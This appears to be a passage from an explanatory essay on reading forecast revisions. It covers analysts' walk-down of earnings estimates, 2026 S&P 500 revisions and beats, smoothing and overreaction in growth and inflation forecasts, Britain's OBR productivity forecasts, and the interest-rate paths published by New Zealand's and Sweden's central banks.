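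Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, asked whether managers encourage analysts to lower their estimates when they or their company plan to sell shares. A company may issue new shares after it reports, and managers often sell their own shares then, so both benefit if the price has just risen. The walk-down was most pronounced where the company or its insiders were net sellers after the announcement. Not every test has found this link, though. Among companies that only just met the estimate, there are signs that managers had talked analysts down, but not that they did so more when they were selling shares.

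A company that plans to buy back its shares can have the opposite incentive, because it would prefer a low price. Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) considered whether such companies let estimates rise to a level that they will deliberately miss. A reader who knows only that managers like to beat estimates would misread such a rise as confidence.

Analysts have their own reasons to cooperate with managers. Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who wanted to please managers gave their guidance more weight than its credibility and usefulness justified, especially before share offerings that might bring the analysts' banks business. Their forecasts became less accurate, but on average their banks were more likely to win the work. The same analysts were optimistic about the longer term. This combination suits a company about to sell shares, because high long-term forecasts support the price and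 low short-term forecasts are easier to beat.

Earnings estimates fall partly because analysts leave good news out of them. In research described by Washington University in St. Louis, analysts avoided raising their estimates after good news and more often conveyed it through other signals in their reports. Clients who pay for the full reports therefore see good news that is missing from the estimates in commercial databases.

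### Finding the unexpected part of a revision

Earnings estimates usually fall during a quarter, so only the difference between a revision and the usual cut over the same part of the quarter is news. In the second quarter of 2026, the earnings estimate for the S&P 500 rose 3.4%, from $78.84 to $81.54, the largest rise since the second quarter of 2021. Butters gives the average change over four periods, and the size of the news depends on which average is used as the usual cut.

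| Period used for the average | Usual change during a quarter | Unexpected revision, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past 5 years | −2.0% | +5.4 points |
| Past 10 years | −2.7% | +6.1 points |
| Past 15 years | −3.3% | +6.7 points |
| Past 20 years | −4.2% | +7.6 points |

Measured against the ten-year average, the good news amounted to about six points, nearly twice the headline figure. The longest of the four windows gives an estimate about 40% larger than the shortest, but the quarter was unusual by all four.

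A recent window is probably the better guide here. The averages for the overlapping periods imply that the usual cut in each separate five-year block, from oldest to most recent, was about 6.9%, 4.5%, 3.4% and 2.0%. The first block includes the financial crisis, but the cuts kept shrinking afterwards, so a twenty-year average reflects habits that analysts seem to have partly abandoned. However, single quarters matter more in a short window. The twenty quarters before this one begin with the second quarter of 2021, when estimates rose by 7.7%, and without that quarter the average cut would be 2.5% instead of 2.0%.

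The drift may have changed again since. Estimates rose by 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025, the first increase since late 2021 (FactSet, *Earnings Insight*, 2025), and by 0.5% in the next quarter (Butters, *Analysts Increased EPS Estimates for S&P 500 Companies for 2nd Straight Quarter*, 2026). They then fell by 1.5% in the first two months of 2026 (Butters, *Analysts Lowering Quarterly EPS Estimates for First Time Since Q2 2025*, 2026). Someone who used only these three quarters as the norm would have expected a fall of about 0.3% and calculated the unexpected revision as 3.7 points. Three quarters are too few to establish a new pattern, but FactSet reported in the autumn of 2026 that estimates were rising for the third quarter in a row. If they keep rising, a rise will no longer be unexpected.

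Some of the second quarter's revision may also have repeated public information. Analysts raised their estimates for energy companies by 61.5%, by far the largest increase in any sector, probably mainly because of oil and gas prices, which anyone can look up. Subtracting the usual drift does not remove this news, because it was not predictable at the start of the quarter. But an investor who had watched the oil price would have learned less from the revision than its size suggests.

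### What companies then reported

By late August, 86% of the companies that had reported second-quarter results had beaten their earnings estimates, and total earnings were 26.5% above the total estimated, the largest margin since FactSet began keeping records in 2008.

Two companies account for most of that margin. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported $9.11 a share against an estimate of $2.88, and Amazon reported $5.75 against $1.82. Alphabet's profit included a $98 billion gain in other income, mostly from increases in the value of shares it owned, and Amazon's included a $53.4 billion gain, mainly from its investment in the AI company Anthropic. Analysts had not been revising their estimates because of these gains, so it is fairer to leave the two companies out. Without them, the margin was 10.8%, still well above the ten-year average of 7.4%. The unexpected revision was in the right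 direction but too small.

The sectors varied a lot. Analysts raised their estimates for information technology companies by 8.7% during the quarter, and the companies beat the higher estimates by 10.7%. Analysts cut their estimates for health care companies by 15.3%, and those companies beat the lower estimates by 18.1%. If the health care estimate started the quarter at 100, it fell to 84.7, and results came in at 100.0. Investors could have learned almost nothing from the cuts about how the sector's results would compare with the original estimate. A few large companies can swing a sector's total, so the close match between the results and the original estimate is partly luck, but an investor who took the cuts at face value would have underestimated the sector's results by 15%.

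In the third quarter, estimates rose again but the results were less impressive. The estimate went up by 1.2% from the end of June to the end of August, according to Butters's *Analysts Increasing EPS Estimates for S&P 500 Companies For 2nd Straight Quarter* (2026). Over those two months it falls by 1.7% on the five-year average and 3.1% on the twenty-year average, so the unexpected revision was between 2.9 and 4.3 points. When 88% of companies had reported, 84% of them had beaten their estimates, a larger share than usual. But total earnings were only 2.7% above the estimate, compared with a five-year average of 7.5%, and this was on course to be the smallest margin since late 2022, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

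Adding the revision to the beat explains much of the puzzle. Starting from 100 at the end of June, the estimate rose to 101.2 and companies reported about 103.9. With the five-year average revision and beat, the estimate would have fallen to 98.3 and companies would have reported about 105.7. Relative to the June estimate, then, results were slightly worse than usual, even though estimates had risen. This comparison ignores any changes analysts made in September, and the second quarter's investment gains inflate the average beat. Without that quarter, the average beat would be about 6.5% and the usual result 104.7, still a little above 103.9.

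Part of the upward revision seems to have replaced the usual earnings beat. If analysts include good news in their estimates, companies have less left to surprise investors with. Strategists at Citigroup, quoted in MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026), explained it differently, saying that the unusually strong surprises of the past year were mostly over. Both explanations could be true, and one quarter of data is not enough to distinguish them.

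Other recent quarters do not show the same trade-off. After estimates rose slightly in late 2025, companies beat them by about the usual margin, according to Butters's *S&P 500 Earnings Season Update* (2025) and its February 2026 edition. Of the four quarters with rising estimates, companies beat them by an unusually large margin in one, an ordinary margin in two and an unusually small margin in one. That is weak support for reading an unexpected rise as good news about the final result.

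The estimates for 2026 as a whole are a clearer success for revisions. The figure was $309.22 in early December 2025, $320.39 at the end of March, $340.52 at the end of June and $361.38 at the end of August, before reaching $367.07 in December. Someone who corrected the first estimate for analysts' average optimism moved away from the outcome. Someone who noticed in March that the estimate had risen by 3.6%, when past years suggested a fall, would have moved towards it. (The increase in July and August owed a good deal to Alphabet and Amazon.)

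### Estimating the bias company by company

An average for the whole index is a crude measure of expected drift, because analysts are much more optimistic about some companies than others. Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man vs. Machine Learning*, estimated the bias separately for each company. They trained a machine-learning algorithm to predict earnings from company accounts, economic data and the analysts' own forecasts (UNSW BusinessThink, *How to beat analysts and the stock market with machine learning*). It forecast quarterly earnings up to three quarters ahead and annual earnings up to two years ahead. The researchers defined the bias as the analysts' forecast minus the algorithm's.

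Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $3.30 a share and the algorithm predicts $3.00. If analysts usually close about half of such a gap over the next quarter, the expected drift is a cut of 15 cents. A 15-cent cut is therefore no news, a 5-cent cut is good news worth about 10 cents, and no change is better still. For a company whose analysts already agree with the algorithm, the expected drift is zero, so the same 15-cent cut would be bad news.

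On average the analysts' forecasts were too high, and the bias was larger at longer horizons. An earlier version of the paper reports that analysts lowered their forecasts as the announcement approached, and that the bias varied substantially over time and between companies. Managers of the companies with the most inflated forecasts were more likely to issue shares. This fits the motive that Richardson and colleagues proposed, but it could equally mean that managers issue shares when they notice that investors are too hopeful.

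Shares in companies with over-optimistic forecasts went on to earn lower returns than others. Investors had apparently not allowed for the predictable cuts, much as small investors took "buy" ratings literally. This is evidence that the expected drift is useful to someone who can measure it, but older research on shares provides more direct evidence about the unexpected part. Jegadeesh and colleagues controlled for recent revisions to earnings forecasts, along with eleven other variables, in their study of ratings because earlier work had found that companies with rising estimates tended to have better returns afterwards.

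Van Binsbergen and colleagues also tested the simple linear formulas that researchers commonly use to predict earnings. The formulas were less accurate than the analysts on data that had not been used to fit them. The analysts' forecasts contained enough information to make up for their bias, and the algorithm that exposed the bias used those forecasts as one of its inputs.

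## Growth and inflation forecasts that move in small steps

Forecasts of economic growth and inflation have less of a steady drift than earnings estimates, but one revision often predicts the next. Economists who have just cut a forecast tend to cut it again, so a reader can lower their own forecast by more than the economists did. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that average the forecasts of a few dozen banks, universities and research firms into a "consensus".

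### Nordhaus's test

Nordhaus regressed each revision in a series of fixed-event forecasts on the one before:

Rₜ = α + β × Rₜ₋₁ + e

Rₜ is the latest revision, Rₜ₋₁ is the previous one, and e is the part of Rₜ that the equation doesn't explain. α measures any steady drift, and β is the fraction of one revision that tends to recur in the next. For an efficient forecaster, β is zero.

In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) tested whether successive revisions were correlated in forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Fifty of the fifty-one correlations were positive, whereas efficient forecasts would have given roughly equal numbers of each sign. The tests were probably not independent, since one oil shock can affect many forecasts at once, but chance is still a poor explanation.

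*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 revisions that four major forecasters and their consensus made between 1978 and 1982. News entered the forecasts slowly, perhaps because forecasters disliked looking inconsistent. Someone who cuts a growth forecast from 2.5% to 1% in a month has to explain her previous month's forecast, while three cuts of half a point are less embarrassing. There were also some signs that forecasters moved towards the consensus.

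Later estimates of β are less uniform. Chang and colleagues found that they mostly lie between −0.5 and 0.5. One of them, by Isiklar, Lahiri and Loungani, is 0.33 for growth forecasts in eighteen industrialised countries. Suppose that β is one third and that the consensus for next year's growth has just fallen from 2.0% to 1.4%. The reader should expect the next cut to be 0.2 points, the one after that 0.07, and so on. The further cuts add up to

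0.6 × β / (1 − β) = 0.3 points

so her own forecast should be 1.1%. She has moved half as far again as the consensus.

Now suppose the next cut is only 0.1, which takes the consensus to 1.3%. Newspapers will report that economists have turned gloomier, but the reader becomes more optimistic because she had expected a cut of 0.2. She now expects further cuts of 0.05 in total, so she raises her forecast from 1.1% to 1.25%.

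Only the first step of this calculation comes directly from the regression. Extending it to later rounds assumes that the pattern repeats at every horizon, and Chang and colleagues stress that Nordhaus's equation is a test of efficiency, not a model of how revisions unfold.

### How much of the news a consensus takes in

If the last forecast before the outcome is nearly right, today's forecast error is the sum of all the revisions still to come. A revision that predicts later revisions should therefore also predict the error. In 2015 Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko tested this directly, with a regression that Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, describe and extend:

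outcome − new forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (new forecast − old forecast) + e

A β₁ of zero means that the revision was about the right size. If β₁ is positive, forecasters revised too little, and if it is negative, they revised too much. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated β₁ at 1.2 for the consensus forecast of American inflation over the coming year. Across thirteen economic variables, their estimates averaged about 0.7, and eight were significantly positive.

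A coefficient of 1.2 is large. If the consensus rises from 2.0% to 2.5%, inflation will on average come in at 3.1%, 0.6 points above the new forecast. The revision covers 0.5 points of a 1.1-point move, or 45% of it.

A simple model of smoothing gives the same fraction. Let H be the best estimate that anyone could make by pooling all the forecasters' information, and suppose that each new consensus F is a mixture of the old one and H:

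Fₜ = λ × Fₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) × Hₜ

Rearranging this gives

Hₜ − Fₜ = [λ / (1 − λ)] × (Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁)

The remaining gap is proportional to the revision, so β₁ equals λ / (1 − λ). If β₁ is 1.2, λ is 0.55 and the consensus closes 45% of the gap each quarter. After four quarters, it reflects about 91% of a piece of news. With the average coefficient of 0.7, it closes 59% of the gap in the first quarter.

In the earlier formula for how much weight to give a revision, noise and changes in bias kept the weight below one. Smoothing can push it above one, because the forecasters have held back part of their response. For the inflation consensus, the weight is about 2.2.

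If each forecaster sees only part of the evidence, and sees it imperfectly, she is right to respond cautiously. The average response is then too small, even though no forecaster has made a mistake. Coibion and Gorodnichenko therefore did not conclude that forecasters are irrational.

### Individuals who move too far

To check whether individuals really are so sensible, Bordalo and colleagues ran the regression on individual forecasters as well as on the consensus. They used 22 series from two American surveys, covering growth, inflation, unemployment, investment, interest rates and other variables. Of the 22 series, the consensus moved too little in 17, while individual forecasters moved too far in 14.

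The two results are compatible because each forecaster responds to her own evidence and not to everyone else's. Suppose inflation is going to be one point higher than everybody expected. Each forecaster watches a different indicator, which is right on average but has a noise variance three times the variance of inflation surprises. She should revise her forecast by 1 / (1 + 3), or a quarter, of what her indicator shows. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters typically react about 50% too strongly, which here means revising by 37.5%. The table shows three of the many forecasters.

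| | Indicator shows | Justified revision | Actual revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | +3 | +0.75 | +1.13 |
| Forecaster B | +1 | +0.25 | +0.38 |
| Forecaster C | −1 | −0.25 | −0.38 |
| Average | +1 | +0.25 | +0.38 |

Each forecaster has revised her forecast too much for the evidence she saw. But the noise in their indicators cancels out across many forecasters, so the pooled evidence justifies a revision of almost the full point, and the consensus has moved by only 0.38. Someone who sees only Forecaster A's revision should shrink it by a third, while someone who sees only the consensus revision should multiply it by about 2.7.

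A negative coefficient could also be an artefact. If a forecaster's number is accidentally a little too high, her measured revision goes up and her measured error goes down, so the two will seem to move in opposite directions. Bordalo and colleagues dealt with this by using the revision for one quarter to predict the error for a different one, and forecasters still appeared to overreact.

Individual forecasters do not always overreact. They revised their forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates too little. A study by Dovern and others across many countries found that individuals also revised their growth forecasts too little, though the problem was smaller than in the average forecast. A reader therefore needs to know whether a forecast comes from one person or a panel, and should not assume that an individual overreacts without checking the record.

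### Forecasts by official staff

Economists at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, prepare forecasts for policymakers before each meeting on interest rates, in a document long known as the Greenbook. *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?* (Messina, Sinclair and Stekler, 2014) applies the same kind of regression to the Greenbook's forecasts of growth, unemployment and two measures of inflation from 1975 to 2008.

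They found no smoothing. Of sixteen coefficients, twelve were statistically indistinguishable from zero and four were significantly negative. When the staff raised their growth forecast for the next quarter by one point, growth came in about half a point below the new figure on average. For revisions made between four and three quarters ahead, the shortfall was 0.83 points, so readers should have accepted only about a sixth of the change. The paper goes too far in describing such revisions as sometimes being in the wrong direction, because that would require a coefficient below −1 and none of the sixteen was that low.

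The staff's errors had more to do with recessions. Four quarters ahead, their growth forecasts were almost unbiased on average, but they were about 2.9 points too high for quarters that turned out to be in a recession and about half a point too low for the rest. Correcting for the average bias would have barely changed the forecasts and left the large recession errors in place.

Messina and colleagues repeated the exercise with the Survey of Professional Forecasters over much the same period. The survey's consensus smoothed its unemployment forecasts at every horizon, with coefficients of about 0.4 to 0.5. It overreacted so strongly on consumer prices that revisions for the current and next quarter were, on average, almost entirely mistaken. They found no significant effect for the GDP deflator, a broader measure of inflation. Bordalo and colleagues found a coefficient of 1.41 for the deflator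 in the same survey, but their data start in 1968 and concern inflation over a whole year, not a single quarter. The right multiplier seems to depend on the period and the horizon, so borrowing one from a different setting is risky.

The evidence on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes growth forecasts for most of the world's countries, points towards mild smoothing. In a 2006 study, Masahiro Ashiya tested forecast revisions by the IMF and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Chang and colleagues list his estimates of β as small but positive. A small β means that readers should adjust the forecast only slightly. If β were 0.1, a half-point cut in an IMF growth forecast would imply further cuts of about 0.06 points.

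### Why the correlation is hard to interpret

Chang and colleagues treat a published forecast as the output of a statistical model plus the forecaster's intuition, and show that the sign of β depends on how the intuition behaves. They argue that a positive β therefore does not establish smoothing, nor does a negative β establish overreaction.

The simplest case is a forecaster who responds to news perfectly but adds some fresh noise to each forecast. If she happens to be too high this month, her next revision will tend to be downward, because the accident will not repeat itself. In the notation used earlier, with V_H for the variance of honest changes and V_n for the variance of the noise,

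β = −V_n / (V_H + 2V_n)

If honest changes have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, β is −0.17. A researcher might wrongly report that she overreacts to news. If her forecasts were pure noise, β would be −0.5.

Noise can also hide smoothing. Suppose a forecaster closes only two thirds of the gap in each round, which would give a β of one third if her forecasts were otherwise exact. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.4 brings β down to zero, so she passes Nordhaus's test even though her forecasts are both slow to adjust and erratic.

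A reader can use β without knowing why the forecaster revises in small steps. If one cut has usually been followed by another, a further cut is likely after each one, whether the cause is caution, stale data or a wish to stay near the consensus. The cause matters when the reader wants to know whether the habit will last, or what the forecaster privately believes. A forecaster who smooths her revisions to protect her reputation already expects the next cut, while one who is slow to read the data does not.

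### The January rise

Some revisions recur at the same time each year. In *Professional Forecasters and January*, Franses (2019) studied monthly consensus forecasts of the next calendar year's growth for twelve countries and the euro area, mostly from 1995 to 2018. Every January, forecasters tended to raise their growth forecasts by an extra quarter of a percentage point on average, and to lower their unemployment forecasts. Franses attributes this to New Year optimism and notes that consumer confidence tends to peak in January.

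The January figure is not strictly a revision, however, because "next year" now refers to a different year. In December 2018 the consensus forecast for American growth in the next year, 2019, was 2.59%. In January 2019 the consensus for the next year, by then 2020, was 1.85%, or 0.74 points lower. The forecast for 2019 had fallen by only 0.08 points, to 2.51%.

Forecasts usually rise in January, when the target year changes. In all thirteen series, forecasters lowered their figures on average in the other eleven months. American forecasts fell by about 0.03 points a month, or roughly a third of a point between January and December, and then rose by about the same amount when the target year changed. Because the January rise is a predictable result of the forecasters' bias, it isn't evidence that the economy has improved.

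Franses also reports that January forecasts had absolute errors about 15% larger than those made in other months, and concludes that the optimism makes them worse. But some of the difference must come from the forecast horizon, which he does not adjust for. The target year ends almost two years after a January forecast and a little over one year after a December forecast, and more distant years are harder to forecast.

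Mixing the January jumps with the other revisions also distorted the efficiency test, hiding the tendency for one cut to lead to another. With the jumps included, Franses found no sign of smoothing in any of the thirteen series. When he left them out, β was positive in all thirteen, at 0.08 to 0.21, and statistically significant everywhere except Norway.

### Inflation and productivity forecasts in Britain

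Forecasts can be biased even when their revisions look efficient. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) examines a monthly survey in which about 70 fund managers forecast British inflation for each December from 1994 to 2000. In six of the seven years, the average forecast was mostly above the outcome. Yet the forecasts moved along a jagged path, as efficient ones should, and tests on the revisions found no significant inefficiency. Seven years is a small sample, though, and a single shock late in a year can put all 23 monthly forecasts for that year on the same side of the outcome.

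Forecasts of British productivity had a worse record, and their revisions were also slow. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts behind the government's budgets. It has to estimate trend productivity growth, the rate at which output per hour worked can keep rising, because faster growth brings in more tax. Thwaites and Christensen (2025) explain in *Trend setters* that productivity grew by 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.5% a year in the decade after it. In March 2025 the OBR expected growth to recover to about 1.25%, roughly halfway between those two rates. Growth since the pandemic had been 0.1% a year.

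The OBR has revised this estimate mostly downwards. It cut the estimate by 0.6 percentage points in November 2017, by 0.1 in March 2020 and, according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year*, by 0.3 in November 2025. Working backwards and ignoring smaller changes puts the estimate at a little under 2% before the first of these cuts and about 1.35% after it.

The first cut offers a rough test of levels against revisions. Suppose three readers saw the new figure in November 2017. The first accepted it. The second assumed the OBR had responded to only half of the bad news, as the inflation consensus tends to, and so cut the forecast by the same amount again. The third ignored the OBR and used the average for the decade after the crisis.

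| Approach in November 2017 | Expected productivity growth a year |
|---|---|
| Accept the OBR's new figure | 1.35% |
| Double the OBR's cut | 0.75% |
| Use the average since the crisis | 0.5% |
| *Actual growth since the pandemic* | *0.1%* |

Doubling the cut would have halved the error. The comparison is a little unfair to all three readers, because nobody in 2017 could have foreseen the pandemic, but their ranking would be the same for any outcome below about 0.6%. The direction of the revision was therefore more useful than the level. The reader who looked at the published productivity figures did better still, so the cut gave her no information she could not have found herself.

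After the small cut of 2020, the revisions stopped for more than five years while growth stayed close to zero. A reader who relied on revisions to signal trouble would have had no warning.

The November 2025 cut could have misled someone who took it as fresh news. A month earlier, Thwaites and Christensen argued that a downgrade was overdue because of old trends, not because of anything that had happened since March. The latest evidence was rather good. Official figures showed productivity falling by 0.5% in the year to mid-2025, but they relied on a faulty employment survey. Using tax records, Thwaites and Christensen estimated that productivity had risen by 1.6%, whereas the OBR had expected a 0.7% fall.

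Like the inflation forecasters studied by Baley and Turen, the OBR may revise rarely because each change is costly. Thwaites and Christensen calculated that lowering forecast productivity growth by 0.2 points would open a £14 billion gap in the public finances by 2029–30. They accept that there is also an innocent reason for long gaps between revisions. Productivity figures are so erratic, and statisticians revise them so often, that a single year's data should not change an estimate of the trend by much. They still wanted the OBR to review the estimate every year and to be clearer about what leads it to change its mind. The OBR set out its approach in *Forecasting productivity* (2025), published with the November forecast.

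Most of the cut was predictable before the OBR announced it. The press had been reporting for weeks that a downgrade was coming, and City AM's *OBR to downgrade growth forecasts ‘in every year’ to 2030* put its likely size at up to 0.3 points. A comparison with other forecasters also pointed to a cut. The OBR expected the economy to grow by 1.9% in 2026, while City forecasts ranged from 0.9% to 1.4% and the Bank of England expected 1.2%. In November the OBR cut its forecast to 1.4%, which closed about two thirds of the gap to the middle of the City range.

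The new forecast was still at the top of that range, and it still assumed a recovery. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* reports that the new forecast puts trend productivity growth at 0.7% in 2026, rising gradually to 1.0% in 2030. Earlier forecasts had also put the improvement a few years ahead. The OBR's record of three cuts suggests that its next large revision will be downwards too, though the 1.6% growth that Thwaites and Christensen found makes that less certain.

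## Central banks' forecasts of their own interest rates

Some central banks publish a *rate path*, a forecast of their own interest rate over the next two or three years. Unlike the OBR, which can do little about the productivity growth it forecasts, a central bank decides the rate it is forecasting. Even so, these forecasts have been good only for about six months ahead and poor beyond that, though their revisions have sometimes been useful.

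New Zealand's central bank was the first to publish a forecast path for its interest rate, in 2000, and those of Norway and Sweden followed. The Federal Reserve publishes a quarterly chart, the "dot plot", instead of a single path. Its anonymous dots show where each policymaker expects the rate to be over the next few years and in the long run.

### Why a bank wants its path believed

Households and companies often borrow for years, and the rates they pay depend on where lenders expect short-term rates to go. If a central bank convinces lenders that its rate will stay low, it makes long-term loans cheaper immediately.

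Mainly Macro's *Central bank interest rate forecasts* (2012) gives another motive for publishing an interest rate path. A central bank that promises low inflation can be tempted to break the promise once people have acted on it. Publishing a path, and following it when the economy develops as expected, helps the bank show that it keeps its word. The post also includes an imagined reply from the economist Charles Goodhart, that events never turn out as expected, so the bank never gets the chance to show this.

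The Swedish central bank, the Riksbank, began publishing its interest rate path in 2007 to be more open. Central Banking's *Riksbank claims rate forecast success, despite inaccuracies* reports that the bank also found it too restrictive to base its other forecasts on a constant rate or on market expectations. The Riksbank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2011) describes the path as "a forecast, not a promise".

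### How far ahead the forecasts were useful

Goodhart and Lim (2011), in *Interest Rate Forecasts*, tested 28 quarterly forecasts that New Zealand's central bank made between 2000 and 2006. For comparison, they took the forecasts implied by the prices of short-dated British government debt from 1992 to 2004. One of their regressions asks whether the forecasts predicted how much the rate would change in each future quarter:

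actual change = C₁ + C₂ × forecast change + e

For a perfect forecast, C₁ is zero and C₂ is one. The table gives C₂ and, in brackets, the share of the variation that the forecast explained.

| Quarters ahead | New Zealand's central bank | British market prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 (43%) | 0.94 (51%) |
| 2 | −0.04 (0%) | 0.87 (25%) |
| 3 | −0.68 (3%) | 0.65 (15%) |
| 4 | −1.29 (7%) | 0.43 (5%) |
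| 5 | −1.30 (8%) | 0.53 (6%) |

The bank predicted the next quarter's change fairly well and later changes not at all. Its forecasts of the rate's level stayed fairly accurate for a few quarters, but only because the first quarter's forecast was right. British investors, who had no control over the rate, could predict changes about a quarter further ahead. The two countries are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign here that controlling the rate helped the bank predict it beyond the next few months.

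The errors also depended on whether rates were rising or falling. New Zealand's forecasts for three quarters ahead were on average 0.88 percentage points too high when rates were falling and 0.23 points too low when they were rising. When the rate did not change direction between the forecast and the outcome, the errors averaged 1.13 and 0.41 points. British forecasts showed the same pattern after correction for a tendency to be too high overall. Errors in rising and falling periods largely offset each other, so a test on the whole sample can miss the bias.

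Goodhart and Lim think forecasters combine momentum with a return to normal. In the simple rule they fitted to New Zealand's actual rate, the next quarter's change equals 0.49 times the last change minus 0.13 times the gap between the rate and its average. Suppose the average is 6% and the rate has just risen by 0.25 points. If the rate is now 5%, the rule predicts another rise of 0.25 points. If it is now 7%, the rule predicts no further rise. The bank's own forecasts looked similar, though they returned to normal more slowly.

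A biased forecaster may still be honest. Nobody can predict when interest rates will turn, so a sensible average forecast allows for a small chance of a turn in every quarter. Most of the time no turn comes, and rates move further than forecast. Goodhart and Lim recommend that central banks give a real forecast for about two quarters and then switch to a mechanical assumption, such as no change.

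Their appendix lists every forecast, so the revisions can be checked too. For the 24 quarters from 2001 to 2006, the typical error was 0.94 points four quarters ahead and 0.73 points three quarters ahead, so the revisions in between contained information. Regressing the remaining error on the revision, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko did for inflation, gives a coefficient of 0.27 with a standard error of about 0.3, so the revisions were not noticeably too small. A reader who assumed that every revision would be repeated in full would have had a typical error of 0.80 points, compared with 0.73 for one who accepted the new forecast.

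The revisions followed different patterns in different periods. During the long rise in rates, the forecast for the last quarter of 2005 went up seven times in a row, from 5.81% to 7.47%. The forecast for the last quarter of 2002 fell from 6.10% to 5.14% after the September 11 attacks, had risen to 6.70% two quarters later, and then fell again. The actual rate in the last quarter of 2002 was 5.90%.

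### Sweden's forecasts of rises that did not come

In July 2011 the Riksbank had just raised its repo rate to 2.0% and expected it to be 3.8% by the third quarter of 2014. The table tracks the forecast for that quarter, leaving out some forecasts the Riksbank published in between. The figures come from that month's *Monetary Policy Report* and from later announcements, including the Riksbank's *Repo rate held unchanged at 2.0 per cent* (2011), *Repo rate unchanged at 1.50 per cent* (2012), *Repo rate unchanged at 1 per cent* (2013) and *Repo rate unchanged at 0.25 per cent*, along with ForexLive's *Sweden's Riksbank cuts key repo rate by 25 bps to 1.25%* (2012).

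| Date of path | Repo rate at the time | Forecast for third quarter of 2014 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | 2.0% | 3.8% | – |
| September 2011 | 2.0% | 3.6% | −0.2 |
| April 2012 | 1.5% | 2.6% | −1.0 |
| July 2012 | 1.5% | 2.4% | −0.2 |
| September 2012 | 1.25% | 2.2% | −0.2 |
| April 2013 | 1.0% | 1.0% | −1.2 |
| July 2013 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| July 2014 | 0.25% | 0.29% | −0.7 |

The last figure is in effect the outcome. The first forecast was 3.5 points too high, and no revision in the table went up. Two readings in 2013 showed no change. In its announcement that September, the bank still expected to raise the rate next at the end of 2014, but it cut the rate instead.

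The Riksbank then lowered its forecasts for later dates too. Its forecast of the repo rate in the third quarter of 2016 was 2.8% in July 2013, 1.45% in July 2014 and −0.33% in July 2015, when it also expected a rate of 0.81% by 2018 (Riksbank, 2015). The actual rate in that quarter of 2016 was −0.50% (Riksbank, *Repo rate unchanged at −0.50 per cent*, 2016).

The way the Riksbank chose its path helps explain this. Its board picked a path it thought would bring inflation close to the 2% target in about two years, and assumed the rate would eventually move to 4%. When inflation and foreign interest rates stayed low, the climb to 4% had to start later and from a lower point. Nordström (2020), in *A forecast evaluation of the Riksbank's policy‐rate projections*, found that the path was less accurate than market pricing between 2007 and 2019, mainly because of 2010–2014. In those years the Riksbank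 arguably "leaned against the wind", keeping rates higher than inflation alone required, in order to restrain household debt. Two board members dissented in July 2012 because they wanted a lower path.

*Central bank forecasts of policy interest rates*, which covers the first years of the Norwegian and Swedish central banks' interest rate forecasts, found only small differences in accuracy between each bank's forecasts and those implied by market prices. Both kinds of forecast failed tests for bias and efficiency at longer horizons.

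### Whether following the revisions would have worked

Suppose a reader distrusts the Riksbank's forecasts but notices that they keep falling. Each July she takes the new figure and assumes that the next two years will bring one more revision as large as the past year's. The table compares her predictions with those of a reader who accepts the Riksbank's path and a reader who assumes that the rate will not change. The last two paths come from the Riksbank's 2015 announcement and its *Repo rate unchanged at -0.5 per cent, future rate increases postponed* (2016).

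| Date | Quarter forecast | Published path | Last year's revision repeated | No change in the rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Third, 2014 | 2.4% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.29% |
| July 2013 | Third, 2014 | 1.0% | −0.4% | 1.0% | 0.29% |
| July 2014 | Third, 2016 | 1.45% | 0.1% | 0.25% | −0.5% |
| July 2016 | Third, 2018 | 0.06% | −0.69% | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| *Average miss* | | *1.33 points* | *0.55 points* | *0.67 points* | |

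Following the revisions cut the average error by more than half, but assuming no change, which requires no forecast, did almost as well. The four cases also come from one long decline in rates, which favors a rule that extends the last move. The New Zealand figures show that a similar rule can make predictions less accurate in more ordinary times.

The comparison with investors is harder because market forecasts for each date are harder to find, but surveys of professional investors are a reasonable substitute. In early July 2014, the Swedish money market traders surveyed by TNS Sifo Prospera (2014) expected a rate of 1.24% in two years. They also expected about 0.5% in three months, so they had evidently answered before the cut to 0.25%. The Riksbank's path for 2016 then averaged 2.3%. When it cut the rate, the Riksbank lowered that average to 1.3% (*Repo rate cut by half a percentage point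 to 0.25 per cent*, 2014). In the August survey, the traders expected 0.78%.

The traders were more accurate than the bank both before and after the announcement. They still missed by about 1.3 points, compared with 0.6 for the reader who repeated the bank's last revision. This is only one date, and I would not expect her to beat the market regularly.

Her method also does not predict changes in direction. In September 2020 the Riksbank forecast a rate of 0.00% for every quarter up to the third quarter of 2023 (Central Bank News, 2020), unchanged from its July forecast. The actual rate in that final quarter was 3.75% or higher.

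### Why the revisions move markets anyway

Investors pay attention to these forecasts despite the misses. Magnus Åhl's *How big is the toolbox of a central banker?* found that the Riksbank's forecasts affected market expectations, according to Central Banking's *Policy rate forecasts influence expectations*. Beechey and Österholm (2012) found that both survey and market expectations of the Swedish rate became more accurate after the bank began publishing its path. That could be partly luck, since some years are easier to forecast than others. Investors also seem selective. Goodhart and Lim cite work by Ferrero and Secchi in which long-term expectations responded to central banks' short-term rate forecasts but not to their longer-term ones.

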